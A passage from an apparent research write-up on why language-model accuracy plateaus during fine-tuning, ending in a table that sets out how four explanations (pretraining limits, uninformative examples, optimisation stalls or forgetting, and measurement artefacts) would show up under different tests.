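Training for extra epochs is a poor test on its own. If it raises accuracy only on trained items, the examples may contain nothing that applies to other questions, as with the medical codes. If it doesn't raise accuracy at all, the model may have reached a real limit or the learning rate may have become too low. Repeating the run with a different loss or learning rate would help distinguish these possibilities.

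Researchers learn more from a refitted probe when they compare it with several probes of the base model. For example, the rise in probe accuracy between the OLMo-2 checkpoints is evidence against a fixed limit only if a stronger probe of the base model would not have found the same answers. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main reason for the plateau.

| Explanation | More epochs | More varied data | Refitted probe | Held-out items |
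|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the limit | Output accuracy approaches the starting ceiling and stops | Little gain once the model gives the answers it already holds | About as accurate as a good probe of the base model | Output accuracy stays at or below a well-measured starting ceiling |
| The examples carry too little information | Trained items keep improving, while held-out items soon level off | Held-out accuracy rises again if the new data covers what was missing | Improves when the new data adds something that generalises | Gains appear only on questions related to the examples |
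| Optimisation stalls or the model forgets | Accuracy rises if training stopped too early and falls if forgetting dominates | Mixing in earlier kinds of data limits the losses | Can stay accurate while output accuracy stalls or falls | Accuracy may peak early and then decline, and a different loss or learning rate changes the result |
| The ceiling comes from the measurement | The apparent plateau depends on the marking rules and answer format | Gains shrink when the base model gets the same format and marking | A stronger probe or more samples also raises the base model's ceiling | Output accuracy passes a weak estimate of the ceiling but not a better one |
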